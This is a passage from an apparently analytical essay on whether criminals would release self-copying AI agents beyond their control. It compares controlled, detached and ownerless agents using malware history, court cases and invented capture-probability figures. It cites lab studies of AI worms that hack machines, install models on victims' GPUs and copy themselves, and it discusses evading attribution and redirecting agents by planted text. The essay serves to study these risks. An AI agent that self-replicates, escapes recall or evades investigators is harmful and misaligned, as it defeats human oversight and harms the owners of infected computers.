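The sums are modest for a network of this size. Check Point Research estimated in 2019 that Phorpiex had infected over a million computers, and Bukhteyev writes of hundreds of thousands in 2021. Half a million dollars a year is 50 cents from each of a million computers, or $2.50 from each of 200,000. WannaCry took in about a dollar per computer, which is within that range, even though its payment system was broken. Such income is also uneven. From 2016 to late 2021 the thieves diverted about 133 ether, the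 currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and about a fifth of that came from a single payment of 26 ether.

Whoever ran Phorpiex also wanted to keep control of it. In August 2021 an advertisement on a criminal forum, apparently from the owners, offered its source code for sale. Less than two weeks later the servers were back, perhaps under new owners, and were distributing a new version. In this version, infected computers can pass commands to one another when the servers are down. They accept only commands that carry the right cryptographic signature, so a stranger can't take over the network by sending their own. The operators put effort into making the command channel harder to cut, even though the clipping would have worked without any of this.

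Phorpiex's operators also used the network to distribute ransomware and send sextortion emails, which threaten to expose the recipient's supposed sexual secrets. Those businesses required them to send the infected computers instructions. Clipping had brought in comparatively little when Check Point Research studied the network in 2019. An owner who can send new instructions can switch the same computers to whatever pays best at the time.

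Phorpiex also made infected computers mine cryptocurrency, which means doing the calculations that earn new coins. The reward goes to an address that the thief chose in advance, while the computer's owner pays for the electricity. Bukhteyev's half a million dollars counts only diverted payments, so Phorpiex's total income was probably higher. Like clipping, mining requires no decision from the victim, so it could also earn money unattended. It does need some upkeep, because a currency's rules can change so that old mining software stops working, and miners usually work through shared services that can block a suspicious address.

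Neither scheme needs artificial intelligence. A clipping program keeps working unattended because it only repeats one substitution and has no decisions to make. JadePuffer's agent made hundreds of decisions and got some of the most important ones wrong. Phorpiex shows that a fixed address can keep collecting money for years, but an AI agent would be most useful in schemes that require judgement, and the evidence from those is much less encouraging for a launcher who wants to walk away.

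### Tracing the income

No scheme in these cases was run both with and without control. WannaCry differed from the bank theft in its targets, method and code quality, as well as in how closely anyone steered it.

A botnet that loses its servers comes closer to a fair comparison, because the program and the payout addresses stay the same. Researchers could count the payments to those addresses before and after the loss and divide them by the number of computers still infected. Suppose, to invent an example, that 300,000 infected computers divert 90 payments a month before the servers go down, and three months later 200,000 computers divert 58. Payments have fallen by more than a third, but the rate has only dropped from 30 to 29 per 100,000 computers. In that case the thief would have lost income because nobody was infecting new computers, not because the existing ones needed instructions.

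The reason the servers went down would matter. Owners tend to abandon a scheme once it has stopped making money, so abandoned schemes would make unsteered malware look less profitable than it is. A sudden police shutdown would be a better test, as long as the police hadn't also seized the payout addresses or cleaned the infected computers.

Researchers would need to know which people kept control of the AI agents they launched and which gave it up. Seized servers could show whether anyone sent an agent instructions after its launch. Researchers would also have to start from attacks instead of payments. An agent that loses its victim's key or names a stranger's address may never produce a payment to trace, so a study that looked only at addresses that had received money would miss the detached agents that failed.

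They would then have to trace the money to the launcher and subtract the cost of each launch. A detached agent could earn less per victim than a controlled one and still be the better business if it took far less of the launcher's time. Each launch would need its own payout address, because deposits to a shared one, like the address in JadePuffer's ransom note, could have come from anybody.

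## Does letting go make the launcher safer from punishment?

Payments that help a researcher trace an AI agent's income to its launcher can also help the police find that person. This gives criminals a reason to give up control, regardless of how much the agent earns. A launcher who never contacts the agent or collects money from it leaves the police less evidence to follow.

### What investigators can follow

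A command channel leaves records at both ends. In the JadePuffer attack, each time the hacked server contacted the operator's machine, the victim could have recorded that machine's address. Police with that address can ask the hosting company who rented the machine, or seize it and look for the operator's logins. The longer the operator uses the channel, the more records build up.

A payout channel leaves a public record that nobody can delete. Judge Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. TREA*, a US appeals court ruling on cryptocurrency sanctions, that an address hides its owner's name only until somebody matches it to a person. The blockchain then reveals that person's other payments. The match may come years after the crime, when the launcher converts the money at an exchange.

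Qu and colleagues argue that as an AI agent changes its methods and copies itself, its behaviour may move so far from the original design that investigators struggle to trace the harm to a particular person or organisation. For example, if each copy rewrites its own tools, later copies may share little code with anything on the launcher's computer.

An agent can rewrite its tools and copy itself whether or not its launcher keeps control, so these abilities are not a reason to give up control. Copying can also create evidence. A new copy that rents its own server needs money to start with, which normally comes from the copy that made it. On a public ledger, those transfers link each copy to the one before it and lead back to a wallet that the launcher filled. Even the launcher of an ownerless agent has to make that first payment, build the agent, test it and find it a computer.

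| Trail | Controlled agent | Detached agent | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commands after launch | Yes | No | No |
| Payments to the launcher | Yes | Yes | No |

A launcher who stops sending an agent commands but still collects its earnings leaves a payment trail. Ending the payments as well would avoid that trail, but the launcher would lose the income.

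How much a detached agent protects its launcher depends on whether the police are more likely to trace the launcher through commands or through payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparation gives the police a 3% chance of finding the launcher, commands add a 1% chance each month and payments add 2% each month. Over a year, they would have a 33% chance of finding the launcher of a controlled agent, 24% for a detached agent and 3% for an ownerless agent. If the monthly chances were instead 2% from commands and 1% from payments, the chance for the detached agent would fall to 14%.

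Hiding a financial trail is difficult even for specialists. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled users' cryptocurrency so outsiders couldn't tell whose money was whose. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

### When everyone is looking

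The chance of capture also depends on how many people are searching and how badly they want an arrest. An agent that nobody can stop might shut down a hospital or a power company, and turn a case that one police unit would have handled into a diplomatic dispute.

Halstead and Righetti describe two kinds of pressure on criminals who release worms. Foreign governments may press the criminals' home country to act against them. Foreign pressure led to the DarkSide arrests. The worm may also infect computers in the home country, which gives a government that usually tolerates the criminals its own reason to punish them. A gang that controls its attacks, as BlackMatter does, can avoid more sectors whenever the politics change.

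Conficker's makers also benefited from control, although it didn't make them money. According to Halstead and Righetti, fear of prosecution kept the makers from using the worm for a significant attack. They could leave some 10 million infected machines idle because the network acted only on their commands. An agent nobody controlled would have kept following its launcher's original instructions.

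A launcher could try to program the limits into an agent before releasing it, but a group far more capable than most criminal gangs failed to do this with NotPetya, a worm released in 2017 during the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but some of the companies it harmed were in Russia. It caused about $10 billion of damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimate, much of it perhaps accidental. An AI agent might do better because it can read a victim's files and work out whom it has attacked. But it might also misidentify the victim, and its copies could repeat the mistake before anyone noticed.

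We can add this danger to the earlier profit model, which gave the police a 5% chance of catching the launcher of a controlled agent and a 3% chance of catching the launcher of a detached one. Suppose the 3% is the chance that a single team of investigators succeeds, and that a disaster brings in ten teams. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. If one abandoned agent in ten causes such a disaster, the average chance of capture rises to 5.3%, and the launcher would have been slightly safer keeping control. If about one in six does, the average reaches roughly 7%, the level at which release stopped being worthwhile even for sabotage paid for in advance.

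Controlled attacks cause disasters too, as DarkSide's did, so the added risk of letting go depends on how many more happen when nobody can step in. There are no good figures for this. Specialists also disagree about how far the fear of punishment restrains gangs. Halstead and Righetti estimated a 4% chance that, within a year, at least one team of about ten experienced hackers would be willing to launch a worm that destroys or encrypts data, if it could. The median estimate was 60% among four cybersecurity experts and 90% among 13 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Some of those hackers might have motives other than money, but the estimates are too far apart to support a confident claim that gangs would hold back.

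### A worm that got away from its author

If the police find the launcher, a court may have to decide whether "I couldn't stop it" is a defence. An American court considered a similar question after one of the first internet worms.

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how weak network security was. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise where it came from. He wanted it to spread widely without disrupting normal use of the computers, so he had it check whether a machine already had a copy. In case defenders faked the presence of a copy, he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

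Morris underestimated how often the worm would make this check. Copies piled up and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that they had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage that followed. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

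The court was interpreting a 1986 law that Congress has since amended, so we can't tell from the case what a launcher would face today. Its reasoning would still count against anyone who launches an agent to break into computers and then loses control of it, because that person intended the break-ins, even if the agent committed a thousand times more than expected.

The ruling is less useful when an agent turns to crime on its own. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for lawful work might drift into fraud or spam because it pays better. Someone who told an agent only to earn money could plausibly say they never intended a break-in, whereas Morris had chosen the four ways his worm could get into a computer. That defence would be hard to maintain if the launcher's files showed they had planned a crime.

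### Software that nobody can alter

A launcher might expect more protection from software that is permanently beyond anyone's control. The best test so far is Tornado Cash, a mixer its developers built from smart contracts and put on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. In 2020 they gave up the power to change its central contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Nobody can now alter or remove those contracts, or stop anyone from using them.

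The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six of its users sued, and in November 2024 they won. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that the Treasury could block only "property", which has to be something a person can own. The lower court had compared Tornado Cash's smart contracts to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He accepted that leaving "uncontrollable technology" outside the sanctions law had real disadvantages, but said Congress would have to fix that. The Crypto Valley Journal reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

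The court treated the software as having no owner, which protected the software and its users but did little for the people who had made it. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the ruling left the Justice Department's power to investigate and prosecute people largely intact.

The ruling would also apply poorly to a detached agent. The Treasury had argued that Tornado Cash profited from the contracts, and Willett answered partly that the unchangeable ones gave their creators no right to any benefit. A contract that sent the launcher 30% of an agent's takings would give them that right. Even if nobody could own the contract, the launcher would own the 30%, so the authorities could try to seize that share.

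The prosecution of Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders, shows how exposed a developer can be. Prosecutors accused him of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury convicted him on one money transmitting count but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers. In late August 2026 the judge had not yet ruled on Storm's request for acquittal, but she set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on the two undecided charges, which carry up to 40 years.

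So the courts have not settled how far giving up control protects the developer of a tool that criminals use. Storm's lawyers have cited a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. Tornado Cash also had law-abiding users, including a man who wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers finding out. Somebody who launches an agent to collect deposits on nonexistent holiday flats would probably be in a worse position than Storm, because they have no innocent customers to point to and can't blame the fraud on a stranger who misused the agent.

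The case is also an imperfect test of letting go, because the developers left some of Tornado Cash's contracts open to change, including a register of outside operators who handled withdrawals for a fee.

### Who should answer for an agent without an owner

Under existing law, AI software can't be held responsible. Qu and colleagues note that liability usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

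They discuss giving agents that outlast anyone's control a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's. A court could fine such an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance. They see a danger in making an agent fully responsible for itself, because its launcher could use it to escape liability. They prefer a rule that lets authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds and keeps some liability for people who "materially enable or benefit from deployment", especially those who left out required safeguards.

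Under that rule, the launcher of a detached agent would be liable on both grounds, because they started it and they take a share. The launcher of an ownerless agent would still be liable for enabling it. The power to freeze funds would be less reliable, because it could work on stablecoins, whose issuers can block them, but not on money in a contract that nobody can alter.

A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in February 2026 aims instead to protect people who write code from criminal prosecution, according to the Crypto Valley Journal. It could matter a great deal to developers like Storm, but it is harder to see how it would help a criminal who writes an agent and then uses it against victims.

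Qu and colleagues doubt that liability will deter everyone, because it depends on the authorities being able to identify an owner and hold them to account. They note that people acting out of curiosity, ideology or malice may not care about the legal risk when launching an agent costs so little. A criminal who wants income is easier to deter, since collecting the money gives the police a way to find them.

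### Giving the code away

A launcher who can't erase the evidence might try to share it so widely that it no longer points to anyone. Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman tried this with Mirai, a botnet they had built from hundreds of thousands of routers, webcams and similar devices and used to flood websites with traffic. In the autumn of 2016 Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum.

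According to his plea agreement, as reported in eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, he released the code "to create plausible deniability" in case the police found it on his computers or his partners'. If anybody could download Mirai, having a copy would prove little. He also erased the virtual machine he had used to control the botnet.

Releasing Mirai's code didn't protect Jha from punishment. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site that Mirai had repeatedly attacked, named Jha and White as the likely authors in January 2017, a few months after the release. By the end of that year, all three men had pleaded guilty.

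The release did make later attacks harder to attribute. In October 2016 a Mirai attack knocked Twitter and Netflix offline. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’* reports that prosecutors did not think the three men were behind it, because the code was already public. The Justice Department says other criminals have used versions of Mirai in many attacks since then. Publishing the code gave investigators more suspects for later attacks, but it did not make it harder to tie the three men to the attacks they had already carried out.

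Someone who published an agent before launching a copy might be harder to identify among the other people running it. But they would earn less, because anyone who downloads the agent can replace the payout address with their own and compete for the same victims.

Mirai is a weak test of whether letting go protects the launcher. Its authors controlled it for months before they let it go, so they had plenty of time to leave traces. Jha and Norman also did not retire afterwards, and pleaded guilty to a separate computer crime conspiracy that the Justice Department dates from December 2016. A malware author who published their code, stopped and was never identified would not appear in any court file.

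### Arrest rates and first leads

Arrest rates would be the most direct evidence. Researchers could take malware that did similar amounts of damage in the same years, separate the cases where commands kept arriving from those where they stopped, and compare how often the police identified the people responsible. Sorting the cases would be difficult. If the police never found the author, a command server might have gone silent because the author walked away, died or moved to an undiscovered channel.

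There may also be too few cases to show whether giving up control makes capture less likely. To distinguish reliably between a 5% and a 3% chance of capture, researchers would need about 1,500 cases in which the launcher kept control and another 1,500 in which the launcher gave it up. Halstead and Righetti's list of major worms has 17. Fewer cases would be needed to detect a bigger difference. If the police caught 20% of those who kept control and 5% of those who gave it up, about 70 cases of each kind would probably be enough.

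Court files could reveal more from fewer cases, because they often record how investigators first identified a suspect. If most leads came from command servers, giving up control would offer real protection, even to a launcher who kept collecting money. If most came from payments, as in the Dortmund bombing, or from mistakes made before the launch, a launcher who gave up control would be almost as easy to find as one who kept it.

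## Would a few exceptions be enough?

Most criminals who want income have reason to keep control of an AI agent, but if an agent can copy itself, it takes only one person to choose to launch it without keeping control. The level of danger may therefore depend on the least typical of the people who could build such an agent.

### One in ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 people could build and release an ownerless agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. Each person's chance of not releasing one is 0.9999. The chance that nobody does is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one release that year is about 63%.

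Nobody knows the true individual chance, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it is 1 in 100,000, the yearly chance of a release drops to about 10%, and if it is 1 in a million, the yearly chance drops to 1%. Over ten years, those figures rise to 63% and 10%.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but criminals who read the same forums and news may not. Suppose that nobody would release an agent in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps after somebody publishes a ready-made kit, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing one. Each person's chance still averages 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance of any release in a randomly chosen year falls to 10%, and a year with releases has about ten of them.

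Released agents may also fail to spread. If only one release in twenty grew into a large population of agents, the 63% chance of a release would mean about a 5% chance of a large outbreak.

### Who would launch a worm?

No survey has asked criminals whether they would release an ownerless agent. The closest is Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, in which four experts and 13 forecasters (the "superforecasters" in the table) judged lone hackers, experienced gangs and state teams. Each figure in the table estimates the chance that at least one member of the class would be willing to launch a data-damaging worm within a year, if able.

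| Possible launcher | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist working alone | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for people working alone are high largely because there are so many such people. The survey suggested that there are about a million hobbyists and between 10,000 and 100,000 professionals. If the professionals decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one is willing requires each to have only a 1 in 5,300 chance of being willing if there are 10,000 of them, or 1 in 53,000 if there are 100,000. Halstead and Righetti also note that hackers working alone launched between four and nine destructive worms from 1998 to 2005.

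Halstead and Righetti estimate that experienced teams are 10 to 100 times scarcer than lone hackers. If teams were as willing as lone hackers, this scarcity alone would cut the yearly chance to between 2% and 17%. They choose 4%, near the bottom of this range, because of the pressures that hold gangs back, and because gangs that very likely had the skill between 1998 and 2008 launched no such worm that anyone knows of. They have low confidence in this estimate.

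The gap between 4% and 90% may partly reflect that respondents read an earlier version of the report, without its authors' estimates and reasoning. They also had no chance to revise their answers after a discussion. With only four experts, one changed answer could move the median a long way. Individual answers ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class of hacker.

Someone willing to launch a worm may also be unwilling to give up control of it, and the survey covered every motive, including politics and showing off. The 85% figure corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing professionals a year. For a rough adjustment, suppose a quarter of them want money, which is the share of past major worms with a clear financial aim, and one in ten of those would give up both control and income. The chance of at least one such launch in a given year is then about 5%. The one in ten is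 invented, and a quarter is probably too high for people working alone, because organised groups or a state launched most of the worms clearly meant to make money.

So the high figures are compatible with the claim that profit-seeking criminals would rarely want an ownerless agent, because the exceptions would mostly be people who weren't seeking profit.

### When each copy costs nothing

The number of people who could build such an agent depends on how hard and expensive it is to build. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm captures a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model. The victims' machines supply the computing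 power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines without human help. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. A single attempt to break in succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies tried again. The researchers provided the GPUs for these runs. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on captured hardware in 69% of 32 attempts.

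The worm had favorable conditions, since every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus or firewall software, and each could reach all the others. It still took about five days to reach half the network, which would give defenders more time than they had with WannaCry.

One result weakens the case for keeping control. When given public advisories, the worm exploited flaws that became public after its model was trained, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. An unattended agent's attack methods therefore need not go out of date as an older worm's did, although the agent's prices and payout accounts still could.

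*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tests a more demanding kind of copying, in which the agent moves a whole model to each machine it hacks. Excluding runs in which a model refused, the best open-weight model succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it was copying an open-weight model, not itself. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%, so newer models probably do better. In another test, an open-weight model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. It needed only one instruction and took 2 hours 41 minutes, on hardware that rents for at most a few dollars an hour.

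These targets were easy too. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to look. Outside the laboratory, the hardest part would probably be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving such large files across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, worries more about criminals who use agents they control to speed up familiar attacks.

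Neither experiment tried to make money. It is tempting to think that an agent costing nothing would be worth releasing however little came back, but the same fall in price makes a controlled agent cheaper as well. In the earlier profit model, the controlled agent cost 10,000 to run and the others 2,000. If all those costs fall to zero and nothing else changes, the expected gains are:

| Agent | Gain with the original costs | Gain with no costs |
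|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Detached | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Ownerless | −14,000 | −12,000 |

The controlled agent's lead over the detached one grows from 34,000 to 42,000, because low running costs were one of the few advantages of giving up control. Someone would accept a poor return only if they had no better use for the agent, and running it while keeping a recall key, even one they never use, is a better use.

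Lower prices matter much more to people who expect no income. Someone who pays $500 to have an agent torment an enemy gets none of it back, so mainly the price and the fear of arrest deter them. At $5, more people would do it. Falling costs also increase the number of people who could release an ownerless agent. If that number rose from 10,000 to 100,000, and each person still had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing one in a given year, at least one release a year would be almost certain.

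### Losing an agent by accident

A criminal who wants to keep control of an agent can still lose it. The police may arrest the only person with the password, or that person may die or lose the password. A stop command may also have a bug that nobody discovers until someone needs the command, much as Morris's limit on copying failed to restrain his worm.

Suppose 1,000 criminals run self-copying agents that they can recall, and each has a 2% chance of permanently losing control within a year. If one in ten of the lost agents can survive unaided, there would be two such agents a year on average, and about an 86% chance of at least one, even though none of the criminals wanted this to happen. Some of these agents would be detached but not ownerless, because a partner could still open the payout address.

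Again, the cases are probably not independent, since one police operation might arrest dozens of people at once. But the accidental route requires only that many ordinary criminals, with no unusual motives, use agents that can keep running without them.

The profit motive gives criminals good reason to keep a key that can recall an agent, but much less reason to plan for what the agent does once the key is gone. A criminal could build an agent that shuts down unless it receives a signal every week, so it would stop after an arrest. But the income would also stop if the criminal fell ill or had to stay offline for a while, and most of the benefit of a clean shutdown would go to strangers.

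### Software that outlived its operators

This has already happened with conventional malware. The best-documented case is Conficker, the worm that became too conspicuous for its makers to use freely. Infected computers checked a long list of web addresses for orders every day, and in early 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking all of them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how this cut the makers off, apart from two slips in March that let them update part of the network.

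Those slips let Conficker's makers regain contact with some of the machines and earn money from them after all. In April the updated computers began to install a fake antivirus program that sold for $50 to $100, probably under a contract that paid the makers for each installation. Close to a million people bought it. The fraud also made the police try harder to find the makers, and in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fraud.

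The makers of the Conficker worm eventually gave up on it, but nearly a million computers were still infected six years after defenders cut it off. National clean-up campaigns had no visible effect, and the infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines. When 6.5 million machines were infected, Vincent Weafer of Symantec warned in Dark Reading that another group could take them over. Asghari and colleagues found that some Conficker machines also carried GameOver Zeus, malware from a different botnet, but this doesn't mean that anyone had taken control of Conficker itself.

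A Russian group called Turla did capture Andromeda, a piece of criminal malware about a decade old. It revived infections that criminals had planted before 2013 and used them to look for Ukrainian organisations worth spying on, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Ukrainian organizations with old cybercrime malware* (2023). The group had re-registered at least three of the malware's old web domains, according to Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, warned in SecurityWeek that old copies were still spreading on USB drives and that other groups could do the same.

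A takeover can be very cheap. PlugX is malware used for spying, not for profit. One version spread by USB drive until it had infected more machines than its operators could manage, which is probably why they abandoned it, according to SecurityWeek. The Record reports that the security company Sekoia then bought the internet address of its control server for $7 and found between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacting it every day. A criminal could have bought it first, and *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) points out that anyone who held that address could have sent the infected machines any commands they liked. Sekoia's purchase instead led to a clean-up in ten countries under French prosecutors and police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

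Malware that has run for many years may still have an owner. Sality had been active since at least 2003 and had no central server to seize, but an operator was still running it when investigators cut off more than 15,000 infected computers in August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that for about eight years it had mainly spread a clipping program, which earned at least $150,000, or roughly $19,000 a year. The operator is still at large. As with Phorpiex, any of the disconnected computers that still run the clipping program may keep paying someone who can no longer control them.

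Conficker, Andromeda and PlugX all kept a command channel after their operators had left, which gave spies and defenders a way in. An AI agent built without such a channel would have no abandoned address for anyone to buy. Outsiders might still redirect it by planting text for it to read, as the attacker did with AIxbt, but defenders couldn't count on this working.

An abandoned AI agent might also be easier to notice than Conficker was. Machines still infected with Conficker did so little that some internet providers may not have thought them worth cleaning. A worm that runs an AI model on its victims' GPUs uses a lot of computing power and moves large files, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists both as warning signs. But an agent that can reason about its surroundings may also learn to hide, while Conficker could hide only in the ways its makers had programmed.

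### How many launches researchers would have to watch

Counting deliberate releases is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 launches is a deliberate release, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 launches without finding one. Even that wouldn't be very reassuring, because if 1 in 10,000 launches were a deliberate release, a year with 10,000 launches would still have a 63% chance of at least one.

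Accidental loss would be easier to measure. If 2% of people who launch agents lose control of them each year, a sample of 500 launchers should contain about ten cases. When investigators find an agent, they could record whether anyone can still stop it and, if not, when and how its launcher lost control.

A better survey would help clarify criminals' motives. It could ask people who know the criminal world, including convicted hackers, whether someone who wanted income would give up the ability to recall an AI agent. It could ask the same question separately about people who wanted revenge or attention.

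The most useful figure would be how long agents last once nobody controls them. Defenders could estimate it by tracking the number of infected machines after the orders stop, as Asghari and colleagues did for Conficker. Agents without a command channel would be harder to count, though. A few exceptions would do limited harm if nearly all such agents died out within days. But if even a few agents kept growing, one person who released an agent out of spite, or lost the password to one, could be enough to cause serious harm.
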